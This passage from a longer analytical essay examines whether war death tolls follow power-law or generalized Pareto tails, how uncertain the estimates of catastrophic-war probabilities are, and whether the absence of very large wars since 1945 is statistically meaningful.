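When Cirillo and Taleb resampled their list to check for errors, ξ rarely fell to 1 or below. They created 100,000 samples by randomly removing up to a tenth of the events above the threshold. In more than 99 percent of these samples, ξ stayed well above 1. It fell below 1 only when the removed events were mostly the largest ones, such as the World Wars. They drew another 100,000 samples from the list with replacement, so some events appeared more than once and others not at all. In fewer than 0.5 percent of these, ξ was 1 or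 below.

However, every sample contains only events from the original list, so these checks cannot show whether the formula holds for wars larger than any that have happened.

### What an exponent below 1 implies

Whether ξ is above 1 matters because a power law with a tail exponent of 1 or less has an infinite mean. Suppose wars are divided into bands by size, such as 10,000 to 100,000 deaths and 100,000 to 1 million. With an exponent of 0.53, wars in each band are ten times as large as those in the band below but only 3.4 times as rare, so each band adds almost three times as much to the average as the one before. With an exponent of 0.67, each band adds about twice as much. If the law held without limit, the average would keep growing as larger bands were included. With an exponent of 1.5, each band would add only about a third as much as the one before, and the average would approach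 a finite value.

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, lists quantities besides war deaths that have such heavy tails, including deaths in major earthquakes and pandemics, cost overruns in information technology projects, and detected fraud.

The power law cannot hold without limit, because a war cannot kill more people than exist. Without this limit, the power law for battle deaths gives any war above its threshold a chance of about 1 in 1,600 of killing more soldiers than the world's population of 8.2 billion. Cirillo and Taleb account for the limit when they calculate a finite "shadow mean". The limit barely changes their estimate of ξ, because no recorded war has come near it.

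### The chance of an enormous war

The fitted power law makes it easy to calculate how often a war should grow to a given size. The chance that a war above the threshold reaches the size of the Second World War is

(16,634,907 / 7,061)^(−0.53) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 percent. For a COW interstate war of any size, including the 44 below the threshold, the chance is about 0.9 percent. Among 51 wars above the threshold, one would expect 0.8 to be this large, and there was one.

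The exponent is uncertain, however, and a small error in it greatly changes the estimated chance of a very large war. The table below shows the chance that a war above the threshold reaches various sizes, using the best estimate of the exponent and the values one standard error above and below it.

| Battle deaths | *a* = 0.60 | *a* = 0.53 | *a* = 0.46 | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | 25% | 30% | 1.4 |
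| 1 million | 5.1% | 7.2% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 16.6 million | 0.9% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.0 |
| 100 million | 0.32% | 0.63% | 1.2% | 3.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.08% | 0.19% | 0.43% | 5.3 |

On a graph with logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line, and the exponent is its slope. All the lines in this example start from the same point at the threshold, where the chance is 100 percent, and then spread apart. Every tenfold increase in size widens the range of chances by another factor of about 1.4. The data keep the lines close together only near the threshold, where there are many wars.

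One standard error is also a narrow range. Spagat and colleagues report a 95 percent interval of 1.37 to 1.76 for the density exponent in the COW fit. The chance that a war above the threshold kills a billion soldiers would be about 1.2 percent at the lower value and 0.01 percent at the upper, a hundredfold difference.

If the power law is right, this uncertainty about the exponent is a reason to worry slightly more, because a lower exponent raises the chance of a huge war by more than an equally higher one reduces it. Someone who thought 0.46 and 0.60 were equally likely would average 0.43 percent and 0.08 percent, and so would put the chance of a billion deaths at about 0.25 percent, compared with 0.19 percent for the middle exponent.

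The generalized Pareto fit gives a similar figure. With the original tolls, the chance that a conflict above 25,000 deaths kills a billion people is about 0.15 percent, and changing ξ by one standard error gives a range of about 0.09 to 0.24 percent. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since this fit covers civilian deaths and starts from a higher threshold, but it suggests that the choice between these two formulas matters less than the uncertainty within each.

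Even the wider intervals may be too narrow. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used similar methods to calculate how likely an attack as deadly as that of September 11, 2001 had been. In a published response, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew 1,000 events from a generalized Pareto distribution, used the method to select a threshold, and calculated a 90 percent interval for the chance of a catastrophe. The interval contained the true value only 71 percent of the time. The method tended to set the threshold too low and overestimate how heavy the tail was.

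If war sizes follow a generalized Pareto distribution, as Cirillo and Taleb assume, then fitting a pure power law may exaggerate the tail. That could explain part of the gap between the two war studies' estimates of 0.53 and 0.67. The simulation doesn't show how large the effect would be with 51 wars, but there is little reason to expect a smaller sample to do better.

### Other curves through the same points

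Spagat and colleagues object in their appendix that the formula itself may be wrong, which is a more serious problem than uncertainty about the numbers in it. They compared the power law with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of war sizes follow a bell curve. A log-normal can resemble a power law over a long range, but its tail eventually falls faster than that of any power law.

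The economist Quang Vuong devised a test that compares how probable two distributions make the observed data and turns the difference into a score. A score between about −2 and 2 means that the data do not clearly favor either distribution. The score for the power law against the log-normal was −0.33, which is close to a tie. Clauset and colleagues had already found that both distributions were plausible for wars from 1816 to 1980, when they measured battle deaths relative to the populations of the countries at war.

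With so few wars, this test can hardly exclude any distribution, so a tie is at most weak evidence for the log-normal. The power law's score against the exponential distribution was also inconclusive, at only 1.6, even though the exponential describes war sizes very badly. Even if wars above the threshold killed a million soldiers on average, the exponential would give each war a chance of about 1 in 17 million of being as large as the Second World War.

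Spagat and colleagues then tried a wider range of distributions and ranked them with the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. For the COW data, the generalized gamma, a flexible curve, had the lowest, and so best, score at 2,140. The power law came eleventh with 2,174 and the log-normal thirteenth with 2,188. They follow a rule that a gap of more than 14 points from the best score is enough to dismiss a distribution.

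This ranking is limited evidence against Clauset's power law because it covers all wars with at least 1,000 deaths. Clauset claims a power law only for wars above 7,061 deaths and says that smaller ones do not follow it. When Spagat and colleagues made the same comparison on the Mars data, the power law ranked fifth or sixth but came close enough to the top-ranked curve to remain plausible. The comparison does show that nothing in the data identifies the power law as the correct curve.

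Researchers can also model all the wars without giving up the power law in the tail. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, fitted one distribution to the whole COW list because they did not want to discard almost half of the wars. Hjort (2022), in *The CAS Year*, gives the formula for a distribution of this type. The chance that a war kills no more than *z* people is

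[*y*^θ / (1 + *y*^θ)]^*k*, where *y* = (*z* − 1,000)/μ

The parameters μ and *k* mostly shape the distribution of ordinary wars. For very large wars, the chance of exceeding *z* is nearly proportional to *z*^(−θ), which is a power law with tail exponent θ. So this model has the same kind of tail as the COW fit, though the two differ for small and medium wars.

In an earlier University of Oslo blog post, Hjort tested the tail more directly. He noted that if war sizes follow a power law, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution. He then fitted a more general formula with one extra parameter that lets the tail bend. A value of zero gives an exact power law, and a positive value gives a thinner tail. His estimate of 0.072 was not significantly different from zero, so he concluded that the simpler power law was adequate.

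That is a reasonable description of the 51 wars, but even this slight bend would greatly change the estimates for much larger wars. If the bend is real, and the other parameter is adjusted so that the average logarithm still matches the record, the chance that a war above the threshold reaches the size of the Second World War falls from 1.6 percent to about 1.2 percent. The chance that it reaches a billion deaths falls from 0.19 percent to about 0.05 percent.

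Other formulas diverge far more. Clauset and colleagues include among their alternatives a power law with a cutoff, which follows an ordinary power law at first and then falls exponentially. An illustrative cutoff multiplies the fitted power law's chance of exceeding *x* deaths by *e*^(−*x*/100,000,000). This lowers the chance of a war the size of the Second World War from 1.6 to 1.4 percent, a difference that no test on 51 wars could detect. It lowers the chance of a war with a billion deaths from about 1 in 540 to about 1 in 12 million.

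The choice of formula does not always matter this much. When Clauset and Woodard applied a power law to terrorism, they put the chance of at least one attack on the scale of September 11 between 1968 and 2007 at about 30 percent, with an interval of 20 to 41 percent. Log-normal and stretched exponential tails gave lower estimates, but the ranges overlapped, and none of the models put the chance near zero. The estimates agree partly because the attack was in the data, so every curve had to pass reasonably close to it.

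The same applies to a war the size of the Second World War, as long as the wars before 1945 are still informative about the present. A war that killed a billion soldiers would be sixty times as large, and there are no observations near that size to keep the fitted curves close together. Clauset and colleagues warn that forecasts from different fitted forms "can differ enormously" in such cases, even when the forms match equally well over the observed range.

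Some participants in the dispute have extended the power law this far anyway. Braumoeller's fit implies a chance of about 3 in 10,000 that any given war would kill 8 billion people. Spagat and colleagues call it an unjustified leap to use the curve to forecast wars so far beyond those since 1945. They are right that such an estimate comes almost entirely from the assumed formula, but so does an estimate as low as 1 in 12 million, and the sizes of past wars give no reason to prefer the lower one. Choosing between them would require knowing what might stop a war from growing once it had killed tens of millions of people.

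## Why average deaths are a poor guide to the risk

Much of the case that war has declined rests on averages, such as battle deaths per year or per 100,000 people. An average over a few decades can be accurate for those decades and still be a poor estimate of how many deaths to expect, because enormous wars account for most of the expected deaths and a short record usually contains none of them.

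### What a short record leaves out

This is easiest to see in a hypothetical case where the true average is known. Suppose every war kills at least 10,000 people and war sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.25, a lighter tail than real wars seem to have. The true average is finite, at 10,000 × 1.25/0.25 = 50,000 deaths. One war in 1,024 kills more than 2.56 million people, and these rare wars account for a quarter of that average.

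A record of 100 such wars has a 91 percent chance of including none that killed more than 2.56 million people. The average war kills about 37,500 people in records without one that large, and about 171,000 in the other 9 percent. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, argue that the historical record understates the true average of violence in this way. Their term for this, small-sample bias, is slightly misleading because the few large overestimates exactly balance the many underestimates. But we have only one historical record, and its average is probably too low. An average based on a single war has an 87 percent chance of falling below the true average. As the record grows, that chance falls only to 80 percent, though the typical error shrinks.

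Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, measures the problem by the share of the true average that comes from events larger than any in the sample. For the invented wars, this share can be calculated using the formula for the largest of *n* draws in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. It averages 37 percent across samples of 100 wars and still 15 percent across samples of 10,000.

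More data improves the average of a fat-tailed quantity very slowly. Cutting the typical error of an average to a tenth takes 100 times as many observations for a thin-tailed quantity such as height, but 100,000 times as many for one with a tail exponent of 1.25. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, calculates that an average as stable as one from 30 draws of a bell curve would take about 1.9 million observations for an exponent of 1.25 and 186 trillion for 1.125, while no amount is enough for an exponent of 1 or below.

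Taleb therefore recommends estimating the exponent first and calculating the average from it. This uses the data better, because every war adds information about the exponent, but the result is still rough. With 100 of the invented wars, the exponent has a standard error of about 0.125. An estimate one standard error too high implies an average of 37,000 deaths, while one standard error too low implies 90,000.

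### The largest war as a share of the total

Cirillo and Taleb use a maximum-to-sum plot to check whether the distribution behind their data has a finite average. After each event, they divide the largest toll so far by the total of all tolls. If the average is finite, this ratio approaches zero as events are added, because even the largest toll becomes small relative to the total. They show this with artificial data from a power law with an exponent of 1.5. For real conflicts, they see no clear convergence to zero, especially when they rescale tolls to the 2015 world population.

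The published figures give a rough final value for the ratio. The 565 conflicts killed about 603 million people, and the Second World War accounts for 73 million of them, or 12 percent. Among the rescaled conflicts above 145,000 deaths, China's Three Kingdoms period accounts for roughly 23 percent of deaths.

These shares are large for a record of two thousand years, but they do not prove that the average is infinite. In the invented world, where the average is finite, the deadliest of 565 wars would typically account for about 9 percent of all deaths. The fitted exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 are stronger evidence for an infinite average. The plot does show that one event can noticeably move the average, however many small wars the record contains.

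### The shadow mean

The fitted exponent is below 1, which would imply an infinite average, but world population limits how many people a war can kill, so the true average is finite. Cirillo and Taleb call their estimate of this average the shadow mean. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) describes the general method. It stretches the data to remove the upper limit, fits a heavy tail, and then reverses the stretching.

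Let *Y* be the deaths in a conflict, *L* the threshold above which they fit the tail, and *H* the world population. The stretched value *Z*, which they call the dual, is

*Z* = *L* − *H* ln[(*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*)]

For nearly all real wars, this changes almost nothing. With *H* at 7.2 billion, the Second World War's rescaled toll goes from 228 million to 232 million. A war that killed half of humanity would go from 3.6 billion to 5 billion, and one that killed everybody would go to infinity. *Z* therefore has no upper limit, and a generalized Pareto distribution can describe it. Reversing the transformation gives the average of *Y* above the threshold:

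E[*Y*] = *L* + (*H* − *L*) *e*^*b* *b*^*a* Γ(1 − *a*, *b*), where *b* = *a*σ/*H*

Here E[*Y*] is the shadow mean, *a* is the tail exponent (1/ξ, or about 0.63), and σ is the fitted scale parameter, about 497,000 deaths. Γ(*s*, *x*) is the upper incomplete gamma function, the area under the curve *t*^(*s*−1)*e*^(−*t*) from *t* = *x* to infinity.

For rescaled conflicts above 145,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb report a sample mean of 17.7 million and a shadow mean of 36.9 million, 2.08 times as large. Raising the assumed world population, *H*, from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the shadow mean to 40.4 million, so the estimate depends little on the exact population.

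They also report a ratio of 2.88 for conflicts above 50,000 deaths, but this looks like an artifact. Adding the smaller conflicts lowers the sample mean from 17.7 to 12.8 million and should lower the true average by nearly the same proportion, which would keep the ratio close to 2.08. Yet their shadow mean falls only from 36.89 to 36.79 million, exactly the 95,000 deaths by which they lowered the threshold. They seem to have reused the σ they fitted at the higher threshold.

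The 36.9 million figure is also hard to reproduce. Putting the published values of ξ and σ into the formula gives about 30.5 million, and Taleb later printed ratios of 3.3 to 3.8 for the same data. These results all imply a mean above the sample mean, but they differ too much to rely on any one of them.

### How much of the shadow mean comes from unseen wars

The shadow mean depends on the fitted law holding for wars far larger than any on record. The worst conflict in the data relative to world population, the Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19 percent of humanity. With the published parameters, nearly two-thirds of the shadow mean comes from conflicts that would kill a larger share. About 44 percent comes from conflicts that would kill more than half of humanity. Under the fitted law, each conflict above the threshold has a 1 in 440 chance of being that deadly. Cirillo and Taleb give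 a similar figure: a 0.1 percent chance of a conflict killing at least 4.75 billion people.

History provides only a weak check on such numbers. The fit to rescaled tolls predicts between one and two conflicts worse than the Three Kingdoms. There were none, which would happen about 20 percent of the time if the fit were right. The fit to the original tolls does worse, because it predicts about three conflicts deadlier than the Second World War. There were none of those either, which would happen about 5 percent of the time. This may be because smaller populations in earlier centuries limited how many people a war could kill.

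In *Moments of undersampled distributions*, Corral (2024) criticizes the transformation itself. He studies epidemics, to which Cirillo and Taleb (2020) had applied the same method in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*. The transformation moves all the probability that the unlimited law gives to tolls above the world population onto events that kill between 63 and 100 percent of humanity, much of it near 100 percent. Corral calls this unphysical, because there is no reason to think epidemics that kill nearly everyone are so likely.

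He then tries other ways of imposing the limit, keeping the exponent the same. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the observed average is 14.0 million and Cirillo and Taleb's method gives 26.5 million. The alternatives give averages from 2.7 to 29.9 million. Most of these curves are nearly identical up to a billion deaths, and a record of 72 epidemics has about a 1 percent chance of including one that large. So the epidemic data, like the war data, cannot show which curve is right.

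One of the alternatives simply cuts the power law off at the world population and spreads the lost probability over smaller events. Taleb and Cirillo had expected a sharp cutoff to give a higher average than their own method, but for epidemics it gives a lower one, 18.3 million. The same is true for war:

| Estimate of the average conflict above 145,000 deaths, rescaled | Deaths (millions) |
|---|---|
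| Sample mean | 17.7 |
| Shadow mean as published | 36.9 |
| Shadow mean as published, with *H* at 9 billion | 40.4 |
| Shadow mean recalculated from the published parameters | 30.5 |
| Recalculated over the 95 percent range for ξ, with σ fixed | 15 to 54 |
| Same fitted tail with a sharp cutoff at *H* | 21.4 |

The last three rows are calculations from the published ξ and σ. With a sharp cutoff, the sample mean is only about a sixth too low, and with a low enough ξ it is not too low at all. The sample mean is therefore unreliable, and the true average could easily be much higher. But the argument doesn't establish that it is twice the sample mean, because that depends on the shape of a part of the tail that nobody has observed.

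Cirillo and Taleb take the far tail seriously because modern technology and connections mean that a war today could reach everyone, whereas a war between Romans could not reach the Americas or Australia. That is a good reason to worry about nuclear war, but also to doubt the calculation, since it implies that most of the conflicts in the data come from a world in which the largest possible war was much smaller. The possibility of killing everyone would then depend on facts about weapons, and Roman and medieval death tolls would be little help in estimating its probability.

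### The charge of naive empiricism

Taleb accuses Pinker and others of "naive empiricism", meaning that they infer risk from patterns in past data without asking whether chance could have produced those patterns. His standard example is the claim that Americans should worry less about Ebola than about falling off ladders, because Ebola killed only two of them in 2016. Taleb replies that if two billion people died suddenly, Ebola would be much more likely to be the cause than ladders. Deaths from falls barely vary from year to year, so last year's count is a good forecast, but a low count is a poor forecast for epidemics and wars because deaths from them can multiply.

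Cirillo and Taleb cite the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was steadily declining, as an early example of the mistake. Buckle pointed to the nearly forty years of peace before the latest hostilities and asked how much moral feelings had contributed to the improvement. The century that followed was the deadliest in history. Buckle's failed forecast shows that a catastrophe can follow a long peace that has a plausible explanation, though it does not refute later forecasts.

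They also object to saying that violence has fallen while the risk of an extreme war may not have. Because extreme wars account for most of the average death toll, anyone who is uncertain about that risk must be uncertain about the average too. This objection is right if "violence" means expected deaths, but it doesn't apply to claims about past deaths or how often wars begin. Readers could easily take a graph of falling death rates as a claim about expected deaths, though Pinker denies making that claim.

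Taleb adds that a single observation may justify saying that violence has risen, but a quiet decade cannot justify saying that it has fallen. One enormous war can prove that an earlier estimate of the tail was too low, but it does not show that the danger has increased, since such wars also occur when the underlying risk is constant.

*Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)* calls the drop in war deaths after 1945 an optical illusion, because a series that starts from its highest point will almost always fall. To test the trend, Taleb simulated 100,000 histories that began with the Second World War and continued with about 206 conflicts drawn at random from the fitted distribution, then fitted a straight line to each. The slope in the real data was about −156,000 deaths per conflict. The simulated slopes averaged −28,000, with a standard deviation of 404,000, so the real slope was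 well within the range of chance.

Starting the series at a peak creates a spurious decline, but the test is nearly useless for detecting a real one. If nobody had died in the conflicts after 1945, the trend line would have sloped downward by only about 32,000 deaths per conflict, and that decline would not have been significant by this test either.

Cirillo and Taleb concede that the number and size of conflicts probably fell in the fifty years after the Second World War. They consider this meaningless because the gaps between very large wars are so long. That is a reasonable view for forecasting such wars, but the fall still mattered to the people who lived through it. Someone alive in the early 2000s was much less likely to die in battle than someone alive during the Korean War. This comparison uses recorded deaths, so although the data may contain errors, it requires no assumption about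 the tail. It can also help show whether ordinary wars have become rarer or less deadly, because that does not depend on the handful of largest events.

The recorded death rate can leave out much of the danger that people faced. In 2025, about 1.9 people per 100,000 died in battle. Suppose, for illustration, that each year also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a war that kills a billion people. This would add an average of a million deaths a year, or about 12 per 100,000, making the true risk more than seven times the recorded rate. In 999 years out of 1,000, the recorded rate would still be only 1.9.

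## The gaps between very large wars

Whether eighty years without a very large war is evidence of a change depends on how often such wars used to occur. The gap would be strong evidence if they came every twenty years, but ordinary if they came about once a century. Cirillo and Taleb argue that the gaps were roughly a century or longer. This is the critics' simplest argument because it requires no estimate of the tail, only the dates of past wars and an assumption about how wars arrive over time.

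### The average gap

Cirillo and Taleb measured the years between successive events in their two-thousand-year record that killed at least a given number of people, and repeated this for several thresholds. The table shows the average gap for each threshold, followed in brackets by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between the individual gaps and that average. The last two columns give the chance, calculated from the average gaps, of going 81 years (the period from 1946 through 2026) without such an event.

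| Deaths of at least | Average gap in years, original tolls | Average gap in years, rescaled tolls | Chance of 81 quiet years, original | Chance of 81 quiet years, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 93 (114) | 35 (47) | 42% | 10% |
| 10 million | 133 (137) | 52 (64) | 54% | 21% |
| 20 million | 247 (261) | 73 (86) | 72% | 33% |
| 50 million | 346 (326) | 104 (114) | 79% | 46% |

The gaps are shorter when death tolls are rescaled to the world population of 2015, because more old wars pass each threshold. A war that killed 300,000 people when the world population was 200 million counts as nearly 11 million deaths after rescaling.

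Taleb's later book gives somewhat different average gaps. For wars with at least 10 million deaths, the average is 102 years with original tolls and 37 with rescaled ones. For at least 5 million, it is 58 and 26. An article reprinted in the same book gives 136 and 52 years for 10 million. The averages probably differ partly because the book splits any event longer than 25 years, a rule that the paper only discusses.

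Such a rule can greatly change the average gap. The paper's average for events with 20 million deaths is 247 years, but the book places all such events in the last 150 years, less than 20 years apart on average. China's Three Kingdoms period, for example, falls below the threshold once it is split. The shorter average is a poor guide to the long-run rate, though, because it leaves out the many centuries before the first of the remaining events.

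### The waiting-time calculation

If events arrive by a Poisson process with an average gap of *m* years, the chance of no event in *T* years is *e*^(−*T*/*m*). With an average gap of 133 years, each year has about a 0.75 percent chance of bringing a war with at least 10 million deaths. The chance that 81 years bring none is

*e*^(−81/133) ≈ 0.54

So even if nothing had changed in 1945, going this long without a very large war was slightly more likely than not. With the rescaled average, the chance is *e*^(−81/52), or about 21 percent. Both chances are well above the usual 5 percent threshold.

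These figures assume that no such event has happened since 1945, which is true only of wars. The list also includes killings by Mao's regime, and a high enough estimate of those would end the quiet period. Among the wars, Korea comes closest. About 3.5 million deaths would bring it to 10 million on the 2015 scale, but only the highest estimates are that high. About 1.7 million would bring it to 5 million, and common estimates that include civilians exceed that, so the quiet period given a 10 percent chance in the table probably did not occur.

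A quiet spell must last about three times the average gap to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, since *e*^(−3) is about 0.05. For wars with 10 million deaths, that is roughly 400 years with original tolls and 156 with rescaled ones. Counting from 1945, the long peace would therefore become significant in the 2340s with original tolls, or shortly after 2100 with rescaled ones. Taleb recommends waiting this long "before saying something scientific", and puts the wait at 300 years for wars like the two World Wars.

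Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion from a different list. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War*, he counted an average of two systemic wars, which engulf the great powers generally, per century over the past five centuries. He concluded that the world would need 150 years without one to establish a trend toward peace. At two per century, the chance of a systemic war is 2 percent per year, so the chance of 150 years without one is just under 5 percent (0.98^150). The chance of 81 years without one is about 19 percent. Clauset's model, which counts only battle deaths in interstate wars, implies a war the size of the Second World War about once in 161 years. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without one is 60 percent, and it would take about 480 years without one to reach statistical significance.

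The same 81 years are much stronger evidence about more common events, such as wars of any size between great powers, which used to happen about once every 14 years. Subject to the doubts about which wars to count, a reader can therefore be fairly confident that great powers fight each other less often, but still know very little about whether wars with 10 million deaths have become rarer.

### Original or rescaled gaps

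The choice between 54 and 21 percent depends on how population affects the size of wars. *No peace in our time?*, a forum post about an earlier draft of the paper, argues that the average gap calculated from the original death tolls must be too long for the modern world. According to the post, more people means more deadly wars, so wars with 10 million deaths should now come more often than they did over the last two thousand years.

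This is surely right to some extent, because ten million people were about 5 percent of humanity in Roman times and are about 0.1 percent today. A gap of several centuries between such wars in antiquity mostly reflects how hard it was to kill that many people. But the rescaled tolls assume that war deaths grow in full proportion to population, and the evidence for that is weak.

A rough way to avoid the problem is to use only recent centuries. If the Taiping Rebellion and the two World Wars were the only wars from 1800 through 1945 with at least 10 million deaths, such wars came once every 49 years. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without one is 19 percent. This is close to both the rescaled figure and the one from Braumoeller's count, though all three depend heavily on the two World Wars. About one in five therefore seems a better estimate than one in two, but it is still far too high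 to rule out luck.

### Whether wars arrive at random

A Poisson process is memoryless, which means that the time already spent waiting has no effect on the time still to wait. The chance of getting through another *t* years after *s* quiet ones is

*e*^(−(*s*+*t*)/*m*) / *e*^(−*s*/*m*) = *e*^(−*t*/*m*)

and *s* has dropped out. With an average gap of 133 years, the chance of a war with 10 million deaths in the next decade is about 7 percent. It was 7 percent in 1946 and it would be 7 percent after three centuries of peace. The world is never overdue for such a war, and it is never safer for having avoided one.

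Memoryless processes also produce more short gaps than people expect. With the same average, half of all gaps are shorter than 92 years and 17 percent are 25 years or less, so the 25 years between the starts of the two World Wars are not remarkable by themselves.

Cirillo and Taleb tested whether large conflicts since 1500 follow a Poisson process. The gaps between them roughly follow an exponential distribution, as such a process requires, and gaps of similar length do not tend to cluster together. When they divided the period into equal parts, the number of conflicts varied between parts no more than chance would explain. Mokhov also found a constant rate in data going back to 768.

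However, these tests cover conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, which came less than two years apart on average. Most were hundreds of times smaller than the wars in the waiting-time calculation. Small wars could arrive at random even if enormous ones did not, and there have been far too few enormous wars to check whether they do.

Clauset's test has the same limitation. He fitted a geometric distribution, the equivalent of an exponential for whole years, to the gaps between the starts of COW interstate wars. In the fitted distribution, a gap of any given length is about 35 percent less likely than one a year shorter. The p-value is 0.13, just above his cutoff of 0.1, so the test does not reject Richardson's model, but the timing of wars fits it less well than their sizes do. The fit also covers only gaps of a year or more, so it cannot show whether wars tend to start in the same year.

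### Richardson's minced meat

The first person to find the Poisson pattern also found the best evidence against it. Richardson (1944), in *The Distribution of Wars in Time*, used a list of wars by the political scientist Quincy Wright, with 299 outbreaks between 1500 and 1931. (He counted the First World War as five wars, to make the entries less unequal in size.) He then counted how many years had no outbreak, one outbreak, and so on:

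| Outbreaks in a year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years observed | 223 | 142 | 48 | 15 | 4 |
| Years expected under a Poisson process | 216 | 150 | 52 | 12 | 2 |

The match is very good, and a formal test found no significant difference (p = 0.3). But when Richardson grouped the same data into eight periods of 54 years, a constant rate fit poorly. At a constant rate, each period should have had about 37 outbreaks, give or take 6, but there were only 16 from 1716 to 1769 and 54 from 1824 to 1877. The chance of so much variation was less than one in a thousand. He also rejected a constant rate for periods of 9 and 27 years.

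Yearly counts hide slow changes in the rate. He compared this to mincing meat, which makes "the fat and the lean" hard to tell apart. A yearly tally also discards the order of the years. The table above would be the same if all 223 years without an outbreak had come first, followed by two centuries of constant war.

Houweling and Kuné (1984), in *Do Outbreaks of War Follow a Poisson-Process?*, made this objection to the many studies that had repeated Richardson's finding. They tested the dates of the outbreaks themselves and rejected a Poisson process. So the rate at which wars begin has probably varied over the centuries. It does not seem to have drifted in one direction, since Richardson counted 143 outbreaks in the first half of his period and 156 in the second.

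This should concern both sides. The critics' calculation assumes a constant rate, but the rate in Wright's list varies. For those who argue that war has declined, the difficulty is that the number of wars also fell between 1716 and 1769, and that lull ended. Even during it, Europe fought a large war, the Seven Years' War.

A rate that rises and falls also makes long quiet spells more common than the formula implies. Suppose the rate of enormous wars is either half or one and a half times its average for long eras. With the rescaled average gap of 52 years, the chance of 81 quiet years within a single era is 46 percent in a calm era and 10 percent in a violent one. The average of the two is 28 percent, compared with 21 percent at a constant rate. Under this model, the danger since 1945 could well have been lower than before, but it could rise again.

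### Rival states and the two World Wars

The timing looks different again for particular pairs of countries. In *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023) measured the time from the end of one conflict to the start of the next between the same two states. They used 2,369 intervals from 1816 to 2014, and counted threats and displays of force as well as wars. Between about 250 days and 55 years, the intervals fit a power law with a density exponent of about 1.3. A power law also fit each of the seven pairs examined separately, including France and Germany, though with only 20 to 39 intervals per pair.

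If the intervals between conflicts follow a power law, then the longer two states have gone without a conflict, the less likely they are to start one in the next year. Because France and Germany have long been at peace, this gives some support to Pinker's claim that they are less likely to fight now than in earlier centuries.

When Okamoto and colleagues measured the gaps between the starts of conflicts anywhere in the world, regardless of which states were involved, an exponential distribution fit better than a power law. This is consistent with the Poisson pattern Richardson had found. Merging many independent streams of events tends to produce something close to a Poisson process, even if none of the streams is one.

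The streams have to be independent, and in the World Wars they were not. Twice, alliances pulled dozens of pairs of states into war at nearly the same time. Okamoto and colleagues found that this produced more intervals about as long as the period between the World Wars than their power law predicted, and the power law fit better once they removed the conflicts linked to those wars. The argument for random arrivals is therefore weakest for the wars that matter most here.

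Cirillo and Taleb accept that most of the causes of the Second World War are related to the First, but they argue that the death toll of one could not have depended on the death toll of the other. That answers an objection about the sizes of wars, but the waiting-time calculation depends on their timing. A war that helps to cause another one 20 years later breaks the assumption that wars arrive independently.

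Counting the two World Wars as a single outbreak would help the critics. The record would contain fewer independent outbreaks, the average gap between them would be longer, and the quiet since 1945 would be less surprising.

### An average of fifteen gaps

Even if enormous wars arrive at random, nobody knows the average gap between them with any precision. At an average of 133 years, two thousand years contain only about 15 gaps. If the gaps are exponentially distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average is about 85 to 238 years, so the chance of 81 years without such a war could be from 39 to 71 percent. For rescaled tolls, with at most 38 gaps, the interval is about 39 to 74 years, and the chance is between 12 and 33 percent.

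The real uncertainty is larger because the gaps vary more than they would in a Poisson process. In such a process, the mean absolute deviation of the gaps is about 74 percent of their average. For wars with 10 million deaths, that would be 98 years, but the actual deviation is 137 years. For events with at least 500,000 deaths, the actual deviation is 35 years instead of about 17.

Real clustering of wars could cause this, but so could missing records. If historians know of few wars in the early centuries and nearly all of them in the later ones, the list will have some very long gaps followed by many short ones. Missing wars also make the average gap too long, since each one merges two gaps into one. If five wars with 10 million deaths were missing, the true average would be about 100 years instead of 133, and the chance of 81 years without such a war would fall from 54 to 44 percent. This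 error is probably modest, since Cirillo and Taleb doubt that historians have missed many wars that large. It is more serious for the rescaled tolls, where a forgotten ancient war with a few hundred thousand deaths can count as enormous.

### Long gaps and unchanged risk

None of this shows that the risk is the same as before 1945. The calculation shows only that the quiet would not be surprising if the risk were unchanged. It would be even less surprising if the risk had fallen. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge this at one point, writing that the data are "not in favor (nor against) a structural change in violence". But they end the paper with the much stronger claim that over the last 500 years humanity "has shown to be as violent as usual". *No peace in our time?* fairly objects that they never compare an unchanged world with one that became more peaceful after 1945.

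Suppose that in 1945 the rate of wars with 10 million deaths either stayed the same or fell by half. With original tolls, the chance of 81 years without such a war is 54 percent if the rate stayed the same and 74 percent if it halved, so the gap is about 1.4 times as likely under the lower rate. Someone who began with even odds would now put the chance that the rate halved at 58 percent. With rescaled tolls, the gap is 2.2 times as likely under the lower rate, and the chance that the rate halved rises to 68 percent.

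Even if the gaps between very large wars are memoryless, people can learn about the rate of such wars from the years without one. Someone who is unsure of the rate should lower their estimate a little with each quiet year, just as someone who suspects that a die has no six should grow more suspicious with each throw that isn't a six. Taleb writes that one can wait more than a hundred years for an event like the Second World War without changing one's expectation, which is true of someone who already knows the rate.

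However, the absence of very large wars since 1945 is only limited evidence that their rate has fallen. Even if such wars became impossible in 1945, which would make their absence certain, that absence is only 1.8 times as likely as it would be under an unchanged rate using the original death tolls, and 4.7 times as likely using rescaled ones.

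## Testing whether war changed after 1945

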